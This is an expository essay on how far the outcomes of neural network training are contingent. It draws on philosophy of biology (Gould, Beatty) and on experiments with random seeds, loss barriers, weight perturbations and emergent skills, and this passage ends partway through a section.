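# In what sense are the outcomes of neural network training contingent? Unpredictability, causal dependence and path dependence

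## Training runs, seeds and three ways to replay them

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog". The output depends on the network's weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. Several steps of training are random. The computer starts with random weights and shuffles the examples it uses to adjust them. If a developer trains two networks with identical settings, the networks will therefore end up with different weights unless the random draws are also the same.

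Researchers disagree about how much such differences matter. Some stress how easily a run could have ended elsewhere. Others answer that independent runs agree on nearly everything one would want from a trained network. The question also matters in practice, as Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Butterfly Effect*. Merging two networks by averaging their weights requires both to have ended in the same region of weight space, whereas pooling the predictions of several networks works better when the networks differ.

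Part of the disagreement is about the word "contingent". Philosophers of history and biology distinguish three meanings: that the same start can lead to different outcomes, that an outcome depends on small earlier causes, and that it depends on the order of events. A training run can be contingent in one of these senses but not another. Contingency is also easier to test in training than in the history of life, because anyone with the code and the hardware can repeat a run with one thing changed.

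### How a training run works

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. It is a single number, high when the network's outputs on the training examples are far from the right answers and low when they are close. For each weight one can compute a slope, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases and the others stay put. The slopes of all the weights together make up the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way against its slope:

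new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The developer chooses the step size, also called the learning rate. With a step size of 0.1 and a slope of 2, a weight of 0.70 becomes 0.50. The computer then recalculates the slopes at the new position and takes another step.

Computing the slopes over all the training examples at every step would be slow, so each step normally uses a small random sample called a batch. The slopes from a batch only estimate the true ones, and a different batch would have pushed the weights in a slightly different direction. Developers often also use data augmentation, which makes small random changes to the examples, such as flipping or shifting an image. The standard run in Kwok and colleagues trains a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for 25,000 steps with 128 images in each batch. The trained network labels about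 89% of the test images correctly.

The weights also need values before the first step. Initialization draws them at random, because units in the same layer that started with equal weights would receive equal slopes and stay identical throughout training. In one common scheme, which Kwok and colleagues use, each weight comes from a bell curve around zero with variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. A unit with 200 inputs therefore starts with weights of typical size 0.1.

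A program computes these draws by a fixed rule from a starting number, the seed, so they are not strictly random, and the same seed yields the same sequence. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), the guidance for a widely used software library for training networks, describes how to set the seeds and switch off operations that vary from run to run. It guarantees the same random numbers only within one computing environment, and notes that results may differ between software releases, between platforms, and between ordinary processors and graphics chips.

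The training recipe is everything a developer specifies about a run except the particular random draws. It consists of the network's architecture, the data, the optimizer (the rule for taking steps) and the settings. Training noise is whatever varies between runs of the same recipe once training has started, namely batch order, data augmentation and the rounding of arithmetic in hardware.

With these in hand one can write a whole run in a line. Let θ stand for the full list of weights and ξ for the noise. Kwok and colleagues treat training as a map, here F, that acts T times:

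θ(t) = F(θ(t−1), ξ(t)), for t = 1, 2, …, T

In plain gradient descent, F multiplies the slopes on the batch that ξ(t) picks out by the step size and subtracts the result from the weights. Since training applies F at every step, the final weights θ(T) depend only on the initial weights θ(0) and the noise ξ(1), …, ξ(T). Fixing both therefore fixes the result, provided that F itself stays the same, which is where the warning about software and hardware applies. Kwok and colleagues checked this on their own set-up by training pairs of networks side by side with the same seeds and deterministic arithmetic, and the two networks in each pair came out identical.

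So in one sense, nothing about a training run is open. It is more interesting to replay the run, which means running it again with some of the arguments of F fixed and others changed to see whether the outcome changes. An experimenter can keep θ(0) and draw new noise, keep the noise and change θ(0), or keep the material of the run and change the order in which the steps use it.

### In what respect two networks can differ

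Whether a replay counts as different depends on what is compared. The simplest comparison is between the weights, usually by the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. It is also the easiest to misread, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the list of weights but leaves the network computing the same function.

A second comparison looks at the terrain between the networks. Picture the loss as the height of a landscape over the space of all possible weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, made two copies of one network, trained them with different data orders and augmentations, and then measured the error along the straight line between the two results. From this comes the loss barrier. For two trained networks θ and θ′ with loss ℓ, it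 is the largest value, as α runs from 0 to 1, of

ℓ(αθ + (1−α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1−α)ℓ(θ′)

The first term is the loss at a point on the line, and the other two subtract the loss one would expect there, given the losses at the ends. Kwok and colleagues estimate the barrier from eleven evenly spaced points. If it is close to zero, researchers say that the networks are linearly mode connected and place them in the same loss basin, a region of weight space in which the straight line between two trained networks stays at low loss. A barrier shows that two networks are in different convex basins, but inferring a shared basin from the absence of a barrier requires an extra assumption, which Kwok and colleagues make explicit. *Model Merging* (2026) still uses the barrier to measure how stable the result of training is to noise.

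One can also compare the networks' internal representations, the patterns of activity that inputs produce in the layers between input and output. Units in different networks do not correspond one to one, so comparing them unit by unit would be meaningless. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by giving both networks the same inputs and tabulating, for each network, how similar the activity in the chosen layer is for every pair of inputs. It then scores the match between the two tables from 0 to 1. Reordering the units, or rotating or uniformly rescaling their activity, does not change the score. Kwok and colleagues convert the score into an angle, where zero means identical representations and a right angle means unrelated ones.

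The usual measure for comparing predictions is disagreement, the share of test inputs to which two networks give different labels. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in their survey of similarity measures, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that accuracy limits how much two networks can disagree. Two networks that are each right on 89% of inputs can disagree on at most 22% of them, and only if they never err on the same input. Low disagreement between accurate networks may therefore reflect little more than their accuracy, and some researchers rescale disagreement by the range that the error rates allow.

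The fifth comparison is of behaviour off-distribution, on inputs of a kind the training data did not contain. Networks that agree on the test set may still differ on these inputs. Klabunde and colleagues observe that high similarity on one set of inputs may only mean that those inputs were easy, and that off-distribution inputs tend to amplify the differences between networks.

These outcome levels (weights, loss basin, internal representations, predictions on test data, behaviour off-distribution) are only loosely related. If two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ in some layer, unless the final classifying layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks with different representations can still give the same outputs. Networks in the same basin can also behave differently. Kwok and colleagues found that networks with no loss barrier between them still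 differed somewhat in their representations, probably because such networks can perform differently on individual examples. A claim about whether training is contingent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level.

### Gould's tape and Beatty's two senses

The idea of a replay comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In *Wonderful Life* (1989) he imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again to see whether the result resembled the original. He expected it to look radically different. His main case was the Burgess Shale, a bed of Cambrian fossils with a great variety of body plans, only a few of which have living descendants. Gould thought that the extinctions had been closer to a lottery among forms with roughly equal chances, so *Pikaia*, an early chordate and perhaps an ancestor of all vertebrates, might easily have died out without descendants. If the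 survivors had instead been much better adapted than the rest, the same forms would survive in every replay.

Gould described replaying the tape of life in two ways without remarking on the difference. Wong collects passages of both kinds in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability*. In some, the tape restarts "from an identical starting point", while in others Gould proposes to "alter any early event, ever so slightly" and let evolution proceed. The philosopher of biology John Beatty saw that these are different experiments that support different conclusions, and he drew two senses of contingency from them in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006).

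An outcome is contingent in the unpredictability sense if different outcomes can follow from the same starting point. In evolution, the starting point and natural selection in a given environment do not together guarantee the result. Beatty attributes this to random mutation, the order in which mutations arise, and genetic drift, which is random change in gene frequencies in a finite population.

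In the causal-dependence sense, an outcome is contingent if it depends on particular earlier states, so that a different starting point would have led to a different outcome. Beatty explains this with a case where the outcome doesn't depend on the starting point. A marble at the bottom of a bowl could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, and its position doesn't show where it began. Whales' bodies, by contrast, do show traces of their ancestry. Like fish, whales have no legs, which makes sense for swimming animals, but they descend from four-legged ancestors and still have the rudiments of a pelvis.

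Beatty thinks the two senses of contingency fit together. In his combined sense, a sequence of events is historically contingent when earlier states are necessary, or strongly necessary, for the outcome but not sufficient for it. Contingency in both senses is incompatible with the claim that selection in a given environment leads to one predictable outcome whatever the ancestor. If we replace "selection" with "training recipe" and "ancestor" with "initial weights", that claim becomes a strong version of the view that independent runs converge.

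Neither sense entails the other, though, and biologists have conflated them. Beatty discusses a study by Jonathan Losos and colleagues of *Anolis* lizards on four Caribbean islands. Losos and colleagues begin by saying that unique past events shape later evolution and that, as a corollary, repetitions of an evolutionary event would turn out differently. This doesn't follow if the repetitions start from the same point. The lizards also show that outcomes can differ at the level of species but be the same at the level of ecological role. No species lives on more than one of the islands, yet each island has its own short-legged lizard adapted to twigs and its own longer-legged one adapted to trunks and the ground.

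Determinism poses a problem for the unpredictability sense, because if the state of the world and the laws of nature fix what comes next, an identical start should always lead to the same outcome. Beatty's 2006 answer appeals to mutation, drift and the other sources of chance. Wong replies that it remains something of a mystery why these should not yield the same results on every replay, and suggests that a coarser description of the starting state might explain it. For neural networks the mystery disappears, because the coarse description is explicit. If "the same start" includes the initial weights and every later random draw, a replay returns the same network and the unpredictability sense is false. If it includes only the recipe and the initial weights, the noise can vary and the sense may well be true.

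In a later blog essay, *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, Beatty objects that restarting the replay from an altered point leaves unexplained how the alteration came about, as if by a small miracle. It shows what difference *Pikaia*'s extinction would have made, but not whether its survival was luck. The first half of the objection doesn't apply to training, since an experimenter can stop a run, add a small number to a weight and continue. The second half still applies, because showing that an outcome would change if a weight were different doesn't show how often runs of the recipe produce that different weight.

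Wong adds that an outcome can depend on an earlier event that always occurs, which makes the outcome both dependent on history and inevitable. This is roughly the case when a developer sets the seed to 0 out of habit, since the outcome depends on the seed but the seed was unlikely to be anything else.

Biologists have since carried out something close to a real replay. As Beatty recounts, Richard Lenski's group has followed twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, which began as clones of one another and live in identical environments. After 30,000 generations none could feed on the citrate in their medium, and by 31,500 generations one could. That population might merely have been the first to get a rare mutation that was open to all twelve, or its earlier history might have made it specially capable. Because the group froze samples every 500 generations, it could thaw ancestors from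 before the change and let them evolve again, and the ability arose repeatedly. Replays from a late enough point in one line therefore tended to agree, even though the twelve lines had diverged from a common start.

Like the frozen samples, checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) let developers rewind a run to its middle as well as its beginning. Researchers have run both of Gould's replays this way. For the replay from an identical start, Frankle and colleagues train two copies of a network with different noise. For the replay from an altered start, Kwok and colleagues train a network to a chosen step, copy it, slightly perturb one copy, and finish training both with identical noise. The more casual practice of rerunning a recipe with a new seed changes both the initial weights and the noise, so we can't tell from a difference between the two results which of Beatty's senses is responsible.

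Path dependence is a third sense, which Wong lists as a separate account. An outcome is path dependent if it depends on the order of past events as well as on which events occurred. Scott Page, a theorist of complex systems, gave the formal definitions. One can test for path dependence by keeping the events the same and changing their order, for instance by training one network on dataset A and then B, and another on B and then A. Reshuffling batches is a borderline case because it changes the order but also counts as training noise.

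### One weight, three replays

A network with a single weight w is enough to show all three senses at work. Let the final loss be C = (w² − 1)²/4. It is zero at w = +1 and at w = −1, and between them it rises to 0.25 at w = 0, so the loss barrier between the two minima is 0.25. The slope of C is w³ − w. With a step size of 0.1, each step replaces w by

w − 0.1(w³ − w) = 1.1w − 0.1w³

Near zero, the cubic term is negligible and each step multiplies w by about 1.1. Near a minimum, each step shrinks the distance to it by about a fifth.

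If the weight starts at exactly 0, where the slope is zero, it never moves without noise. Noise enters if the training data consist of two examples with losses C + 0.1w and C − 0.1w, which average to C, and each batch holds one of them, chosen by coin toss. Each step then moves the weight an extra 0.01 down or up, so the first step takes w to −0.01 or +0.01. The weight may cross zero several times after that, but once it is more than about 0.1 away on either side, the slope of C outweighs the noise however the coin lands. The weight then moves to the nearer minimum and stays within about 0.05 of it. Because the set-up is symmetric, half of all runs end at each minimum. All runs share the same recipe and initial weight, so their outcomes are contingent in the unpredictability sense.

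In the second replay, every batch contains both examples, which cancels the noise. A run that starts at +0.01 moves slowly away from zero, passes 0.9 after 55 steps and settles at +1. A run that starts at −0.01 is its mirror image and settles at −1. The outcome is contingent in the sense of causal dependence, but it is predictable. Runs that start at 0.30 and 0.29, however, both settle at +1. The gap between them widens from 0.01 to about 0.015 and then closes. A small change has a lasting effect near zero but not a little further away, so calling this recipe sensitive or insensitive to its initial conditions is misleading without saying where the run is when the change is made.

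With the noise back on, Beatty's combined notion applies too. For a run that starts between −1 and +1, starting above about −0.1 is necessary to reach +1 but not sufficient, because a run that starts between −0.1 and +0.1 can end at either minimum. The outcome can also be unpredictable while depending hardly at all on the initial weight. For example, a run could train for a hundred steps on the loss ½w², which has its minimum at zero, and then train on C with noisy batches. The first stage shrinks any initial weight almost to zero, so the coin tosses determine which minimum the run reaches.

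The third replay changes the order of the steps. Take two more losses, A = ½(w − 1)², which pulls the weight towards +1, and B = ½(w + 1)², which pulls it towards −1. From w = 0, a step on A has slope −1 and moves the weight to 0.1. A step on B from there has slope 1.1 and moves it to 0.1 − 0.11 = −0.01. In the other order, the step on B gives −0.1 and the step on A then gives −0.1 + 0.11 = +0.01. Both runs started at the same point, used each loss once and involved no chance, yet they ended on opposite sides of zero. The second step is larger in each run because the first step moved the weight away from the second loss's target.

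The next stage determines what happens to that difference of 0.02. If training continues on C, the run that took A first settles permanently at −1 and the run that took B first settles at +1. If it continues on ½w², each step multiplies both weights by 0.9, and after fifty steps they are about 0.0001 apart, as in Beatty's example of the marble in the bowl. The gap never reaches exactly zero, so later training on C without noise could still separate the runs by the order of A and B, which determines the sign of w. With noise of the size used above, it could not do so reliably.

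The example also shows that whether an outcome is contingent can depend on the level at which it is described. One can read C as the loss of a tiny network that multiplies its input by w twice, and so outputs w² times the input, when the target is the input itself. The solutions w = +1 and w = −1 have different weights, and a barrier separates them. Their internal activity differs only in sign, which CKA ignores, and their outputs are identical for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. The network's final weights and basin are therefore contingent in all three senses, but the function it computes is not contingent in any of them.

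| Sense | What the replay keeps | What it changes | Result that supports the sense | In the one-weight example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Recipe and initial weights | Training noise | Runs from the same start end differently | From 0 with fresh noise, half the runs end at +1 and half at −1 |
| Causal dependence | Recipe and training noise | The initial weights, or the weights at a checkpoint, by a small amount | The original and the altered run end differently | +0.01 leads to +1 and −0.01 to −1, while 0.30 and 0.29 both lead to +1 |
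| Path dependence | Initial weights and the set of training stages | The order of the stages | The two orders end differently | A, B, then C ends at −1; B, A, then C ends at +1; with ½w² in place of C, both end near 0 |

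## The view that the training recipe leaves the outcome open

In the one-weight example, runs that shared a recipe and began at zero ended at +1 half the time and at −1 the other half. The recipe alone would let us predict only that the two outcomes were equally likely. According to the unpredictability view, real training is similar because the recipe narrows down which network will result but doesn't fully determine it.

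The case for this view starts from the fact that developers pick an architecture, a dataset and an optimizer for reasons, but have no reason to prefer seed 8 to seed 7. They also present their results as facts about the recipe. When researchers report that an architecture can learn to add long numbers, they mean that other people who train such a network should get one that adds. Yet the evidence is often a single run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) notes that plots of performance against model size usually show only one run at each size. If other seeds give different networks, such a plot shows something the recipe can produce, but not how often it does so.

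### The objection from the fixed seed

The obvious objection is that a run with a fixed seed is deterministic. With seed 7, the program will return the same network every time. On this view, the seed is one more setting that the developer didn't record. Runs that seemed to start the same way but produced different networks had different seeds, so the outcome seems unpredictable only to someone who hasn't looked at the seed.

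Beatty faced the same objection about evolution. McConwell and Currie, in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency*, quote his reply that this kind of contingency "is not tantamount to any mysterious sort of indeterminism", since it doesn't deny that we can explain evolutionary outcomes. He points instead to chance events such as drift. In *Replaying Life's Tape*, he illustrates drift with two populations of 100 whose gene frequencies start out the same and end up different without any selection.

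A computer program drew both of those curves, so presumably they differ only because it used different pseudo-random numbers for each. This illustrates Wong's objection to Beatty's answer.

One could answer Wong by accepting that evolution is indeterministic. Beatty leans that way in his later blog essay, *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, where he doubts that Gould would have welcomed being rescued from indeterminism. That answer isn't available for training, because engineers build computers to be deterministic. The draws differ on a replay of training because the experimenter decided to let them differ.

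That answer is enough if we specify which factors leave the outcome open. McConwell and Currie distinguish three possible meanings of "unpredictable": that we don't know enough to predict the outcome, that determinism is false, or that a particular set of processes doesn't fix the outcome. They report that the philosopher Derek Turner prefers the term "causal insufficiency". In his terms, the view is that architecture, data, optimizer and settings are causally insufficient for the final network. This can be true in a deterministic world, even though adding the seed makes the causes sufficient.

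Turner also reads Gould as making a claim about chance at the level of whole lineages, where some species persist and others die out for reasons unrelated to how well they fit their environment. Each extinction may have an ordinary cause, such as a meteorite impact, but it is random in the sense that the cause had nothing to do with fitness. McConwell and Currie think Turner makes a good case that randomness in evolution implies nothing about whether the world is deterministic. Batch order is random in the same way. A fixed rule turns seed 7 into a particular order, but the rule has nothing to do with which networks work well on new data.

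Randomness of this kind isn't enough for the outcome to be open. Turner also requires the process to be unconstrained, and McConwell and Currie show why with a case in which chance picks which lineage dies next until none is left. The order of extinctions is random, but total extinction is inevitable. Similarly, when training on ½w², noisy batches shift the weight at random, but it still ends near zero. McConwell and Currie conclude that a claim of contingency should name both the process responsible and the pattern it affects. For training, that means asking separately whether initial weights, batch order or rounding affect the loss basin, the predictions or the behaviour.

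### Chance at one level, determinism below

In *Emergent Chance*, List and Pivato (2015) defend the bolder claim that there can be objective chance at a coarse level of description even if everything below it is deterministic. They define a history as a path through a system's possible states. A history is deterministic if, at every moment, its course so far has only one possible continuation. If we group states together, as we do when we call many different arrangements of molecules "liquid water", two histories that always differed in detail can look the same for a while and then diverge. In one of their illustrations, the states are real numbers and there are five deterministic histories. If we round every value to the nearest whole number, all five coincide up to the ninth time step and then branch.

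In another of List and Pivato's examples, the state s is a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the rule doubles s if it is at most ½, and otherwise replaces it with 2 − 2s. The coarse description records only whether the state is in the lower half of the range (A) or the upper half (B). From 1/7 the state goes to 2/7, 4/7, 6/7 and back to 2/7, so the coarse description is A, A, B, B, A. Every sequence of As and Bs can occur, and the starting points that produce any given sequence of t letters fill an interval of length 1/2ᵗ. List and Pivato therefore give all sequences of the same length the same probability, as with tosses of a fair coin.

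A pseudo-random number generator resembles this system. It has a hidden state and a fixed rule, and its output looks like coin tosses to anyone who sees nothing else. The seed corresponds to the starting value of s. This resemblance raises the question of whether a seeded training run involves chance.

On the orthodox view, a deterministic system leaves no outcome open. Someone who knew its complete history could work out what comes next, and would be foolish to bet as if any outcome had a probability strictly between 0 and 1. List and Pivato reply that this argument confuses levels of description. They argue that the coarse description cannot express the complete fine-grained history, so it makes no sense to ask for a coarse-level chance given that history.

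They also offer a test for separating chance from ignorance. A probability reflects only ignorance if it would become 0 or 1 once we learned everything about the past that can be expressed at the chosen level. Before a gambler throws two dice, the chance of a double one is 1/36. Once the dice have landed behind a screen, the chance is 0 or 1, although a person who can't see them should still assign a double one a probability of 1/36.

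The same test separates what an observer can't foresee in training from what the recipe leaves open. If a run has finished but nobody has looked at the result, the result is unforeseen but no longer open. Conversely, a developer who has already trained with seed 7 can foresee what seed 7 will give next time, even though the recipe would still allow a different network. Turner dislikes the term "unpredictability" because it makes contingency sound like a fact about human limitations.

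The argument shows that training can branch at the level of the recipe even if the program is deterministic. It is less clear that each branch has a definite chance. List and Pivato concede that other chances would fit their A-and-B system, and they favour equal ones for reasons of symmetry. For training runs, the chances would depend on how the seed is chosen. If the program takes its seed from the computer's clock, it is reasonable to treat all seeds as equally likely, but if the developer types 42 every time, it is hard to see what chance there was of any other seed.

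Each outcome would still result from a definite share of the possible seeds, and that share doesn't depend on who asks or which seed the developer uses. In the same way, an urn holds a definite share of red balls before anyone draws from it. One can therefore measure how much a recipe leaves open without deciding whether seeds are truly a matter of chance. Knowing the seed in advance is also less useful than the objection suggests, because in general the only way to find out which network a seed gives is to run the training.

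### Why a fixed seed may not repeat

So far the objection has had the benefit of an assumption, that a run with a fixed seed really does repeat. On real hardware it may not, because computers round. In the common 32-bit format a number has about seven significant decimal digits. Around 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸. As a result:

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

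(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

The order of addition therefore matters. Each training step adds up slopes from many examples, and a graphics chip splits this work among many units that run at the same time. If the chip combines their partial sums in the order the units finish, a tiny delay in one unit can change the total.

The rounding errors are usually much smaller than 1. For example, slopes of 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3 should cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic their sum is exactly 0 when they are added in that order, but about −0.000000015 if −0.3 comes second. Even an error this small could matter in the one-weight example. Suppose a rounding error moves the weight from exactly 0 to 0.00000001 and training on C then continues without noise. After about 200 steps the weight passes 0.9 on its way to +1. An equally small error in the other direction would send it to −1. A weight that began at 0.30 would reach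 +1 with either error. Whether rounding matters therefore depends on how strongly a network amplifies small disturbances, which experimenters can test by perturbing a single weight.

Developers can avoid the problem by using operations that always add in the same order, as Kwok and colleagues did for their identical pairs. Delays on a chip also have causes, so training without such operations can still be called deterministic if "the same start" includes the exact timing of the chip's units. But no developer specifies that timing. Including more in the start can always restore determinism, but it makes the start less like anything a developer chose.

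### Two copies, fresh noise

None of this shows that noise makes a lasting difference in real training. The main early evidence comes from experiments in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Frankle and colleagues copied each network either at the start or after k steps of training, then finished training the two copies, each with fresh noise. They called the network at step k stable to noise if the error barrier between the finished copies was below two percentage points. They repeated each test with three initializations and three data orders.

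When they made the copies before the first step, only LeNet, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, was stable. For all the others, error on the line between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing. When they made the copies a little later, this rise in error disappeared.

| Network | Training images | Point from which fresh noise no longer changed the basin |
|---|---|---|
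| LeNet | MNIST, handwritten digits | The start |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, small photographs | Step 1,000 (1.5% of training) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 (3%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet, larger photographs | Epoch 28 (16%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 (20%) |

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the figures are for error on test images. Measured by error on the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 didn't become stable within the range that Frankle and colleagues examined.

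Later copies stay together because of the state the network has reached by step k, not because they have less time left to drift apart. Frankle and colleagues tested this by giving copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run after the copying, with the learning-rate schedule reset to its beginning. The results were indistinguishable from those of copies trained only for the remaining steps.

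For most of these networks, then, the recipe and the initial weights together did not determine the basin, but it was settled after a short stretch of training. The choice of basin may seem unimportant, since ResNet-20 runs from different initial weights had test accuracies of about 91.7%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. The straight-line test is also demanding, because earlier researchers had found curved paths of constant error between networks trained from different initial weights.

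In one setting, instability went together with worse performance. Frankle and colleagues also pruned networks by training each one, deleting its smallest weights, resetting the rest to their initial values and training again. At high levels of pruning, these sparse networks matched the full network's accuracy only if they were stable to noise. The pruned ResNet-50 was unstable and fell 2.4 points short. Resetting the weights instead to their values from early in training, by which time the sparse network was stable, closed the gap.

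### Skills that only some seeds acquire

The unpredictability view would matter more if the recipe left open what a network can do. Zhao and colleagues found cases where it does while studying emergent capabilities, skills that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. Some researchers think such a skill becomes learnable at a particular size, while others think the jump is an illusion created by all-or-nothing scoring. Zhao and colleagues propose that the model from a given run either acquires the skill or doesn't, and that the probability of acquiring it changes gradually with size.

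Estimating how likely each outcome is under a given recipe takes many runs. One study trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to add numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40. Every run learned to handle the lengths it had trained on, but at many sizes the runs fell into two clusters on the longer sums, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs that scored above 20%, and the average score among those runs, rose much more gradually as size increased.

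Replotting results from individual seeds shows how misleading one run per size can be. On a second task, counting, Zhao and colleagues used 250 seeds. The curve for seed 93 jumped dramatically, while the curve for seed 205 was close to a straight line. The same seed produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes, so each point on a curve is in effect a fresh draw rather than the same network grown larger. A jump appears when one draw comes from the failing cluster and the next from the successful one. In part of the range, the average counting score even fell as the networks grew, because fewer runs succeeded, though the average among successful runs didn't fall.

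Zhao and colleagues also scored the addition networks by the largest loss on any single token of an answer, which changes smoothly as the network's outputs change. The two clusters remained, so they are not just a product of strict scoring.

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They made 80 such versions for each data mixture and continued training them on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most versions scored near zero because they didn't produce answers in the required format. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score for guessing among four options. Above 20%, all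 80 scored around 25% or higher. Versions of a model three times as large reached that level with only 10% exam questions.

The average loss over the training data did not reveal the split, because its distribution across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak. But the 80 versions shared almost all of their pretrained weights, so we can't infer from this experiment how often full training runs of a large model would diverge. The split also largely reflected whether a version had learned the answer format, which is a more modest skill than knowing the answers.

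The starkest differences between seeds came from a grammar task. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The question examples fitted both the correct rule, based on sentence structure, and a superficial one, based on word order. On test sentences where the rules gave different answers, a model that followed the structural rule would score 100% and one that followed word order would score 0%. In one setting, where 90% of the other training sentences favoured the structural rule, three-layer models clustered around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The extra layers made individual models more consistent but made the differences between seeds much larger.

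Like other reruns with new seeds, these experiments don't show which of the random draws is responsible. They do suggest that a developer should forecast the distribution of results across runs rather than the result of the next run. If 100 of 200 seeds succeed, the next seed has about an even chance of success, but the share of successes in another 200 will usually be between 40% and 60%. Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting both the probability of success and how well successful runs perform.

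However, even the share of successful runs can change abruptly with network size. In the addition task, highly successful runs appeared only once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer. Measuring hundreds of smaller networks would have revealed no successes and no sign that the next size up could succeed.

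## The view that outcomes hang on small early causes

The causal-dependence view holds that a slightly different early state would have led a training run to a different outcome. The view is compatible with deterministic training. A deterministic computer is the best place to test it, because an experimenter can change one particular cause and keep everything else exactly the same. Reruns with new seeds can't isolate a cause in this way.

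### A marble and a whale

Everything depends on its past in some trivial way. A marble wouldn't be at the bottom of a bowl if nobody had put it in the bowl. In *Replaying Life's Tape*, Beatty uses the marble to set this kind of dependence aside, since it comes to rest at the bottom wherever in the bowl it starts.

Beatty explains the vestigial pelvis of whales with Gould's idea of historical constraints, which are features of an ancestor that limit the variations available to natural selection. Selection had different variations to act on in the four-legged ancestors of whales than in the legless ancestors of fish, and it has never quite removed the resulting difference between whales and fish.

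Beatty adds that chance can supply the early difference on which later events depend. Suppose two populations start out the same, but a different mutation happens to arise first in each. Later mutations interact with the earlier ones, and selection may eventually act on quite different variation in the two lineages. Similarly, if two copies of a network train with different random noise, their weights differ slightly after one step, and from then on they are in effect two runs with different starting points. How far the noise separates them depends partly on how much training amplifies or shrinks small differences in weights.

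### One weight in a million

Kwok and colleagues measured this directly by perturbing one of two copies of a network at step t:

θ′(t) = θ(t) + σε

Here ε is a perturbation with the same overall size as the network's initial weights, and σ scales it down, so σ = 0.01 means a change of about 1% of that size. Both copies then finished training with identical noise, so any loss barrier between them came from the one perturbation. The researchers averaged the barriers over three repetitions.

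They perturbed the weights in two ways. A batch perturbation follows the gradient on a random batch, as if the network had taken one extra training step. A Gaussian perturbation adds random numbers distributed like the initial weights, so it covers all directions more evenly.

For ResNet-20, an image classifier with about a million weights, a batch perturbation of 0.01% before the first step produced a large barrier. Kwok and colleagues then perturbed fewer and fewer weights. Changing a single weight by about a ten-thousandth of its typical initial size (0.00001 for a weight of typical size 0.1) still produced a barrier. They note that this is well below the noise from hardware rounding, so rounding early in training can also determine which basin a run ends in.

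The sensitivity fades quickly. The same perturbations produced much smaller barriers when the researchers applied them at step 125, 0.5% of the way through training. The step size was still rising then and reached its full value at step 500. Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10% of the initial scale left any barrier.

At initialization, both kinds of perturbation led to high barriers, although the networks tolerated Gaussian ones somewhat better. Later in training, the direction mattered more. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the early instability comes mainly from the state of the network and much less from the size and direction of the perturbation.

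Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, had already reported an even smaller cause, differences in hardware rounding. To find which source of randomness contributes most to the differences between runs, they varied one source at a time and trained 100 networks for each. On CIFAR-10, pairs of networks that differed only in initial weights disagreed on 10.7% of test images, compared with 10.6% for data order and 10.5% for hardware rounding. Each network was about 90% accurate, so two networks could disagree on at most about 20% of the images.

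To find out why different sources had the same effect, Summers and Dinneen picked one weight in the first layer and changed it to the next number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. Two networks that differed only by such a change had accuracies of 41.27% and 30.85% after three epochs, but 90.12% and 90.0% by the end of training. Over 100 runs with a one-bit change, pairs disagreed on 10.6% of images, about as many as if every initial weight had been redrawn. Any source of randomness that alters even one weight will therefore produce at least this much variation, which is why the sources looked alike.

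Summers and Dinneen also tested a case much like Beatty's marble. A linear classifier, which has no layers between input and output, has a loss shaped like a single bowl. When they changed one bit in one, its weights stayed close to those of the unchanged copy throughout training, and the final test predictions were identical. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back. The size of the effect depends on the task. On MNIST's handwritten digits, a one-bit change led to disagreement on 0.30% of images, compared with 0.56% when all the sources varied together.

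The two papers seem to conflict on timing. Summers and Dinneen found that the beginning of training was not especially sensitive. When they trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let the noise vary, the spread in final accuracy was nearly as large as when the noise varied from the start. But their noise continued to the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights once. Summers and Dinneen also measured the spread in accuracy, and networks in the same basin can still make different errors. So the basin may be determined early while individual predictions stay undetermined for much longer.

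### Different networks or renumbered ones

Two networks separated by a barrier may still have learned the same thing, because renumbering the units in a layer can move the weights across a barrier without changing the function. Perhaps a small early change only affects which unit does which job.

Kwok and colleagues tested this with an algorithm that reorders one network's units to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. If the barrier existed only because the two networks' units were in a different order, the reordering should have largely removed it, but the barrier didn't shrink at all.

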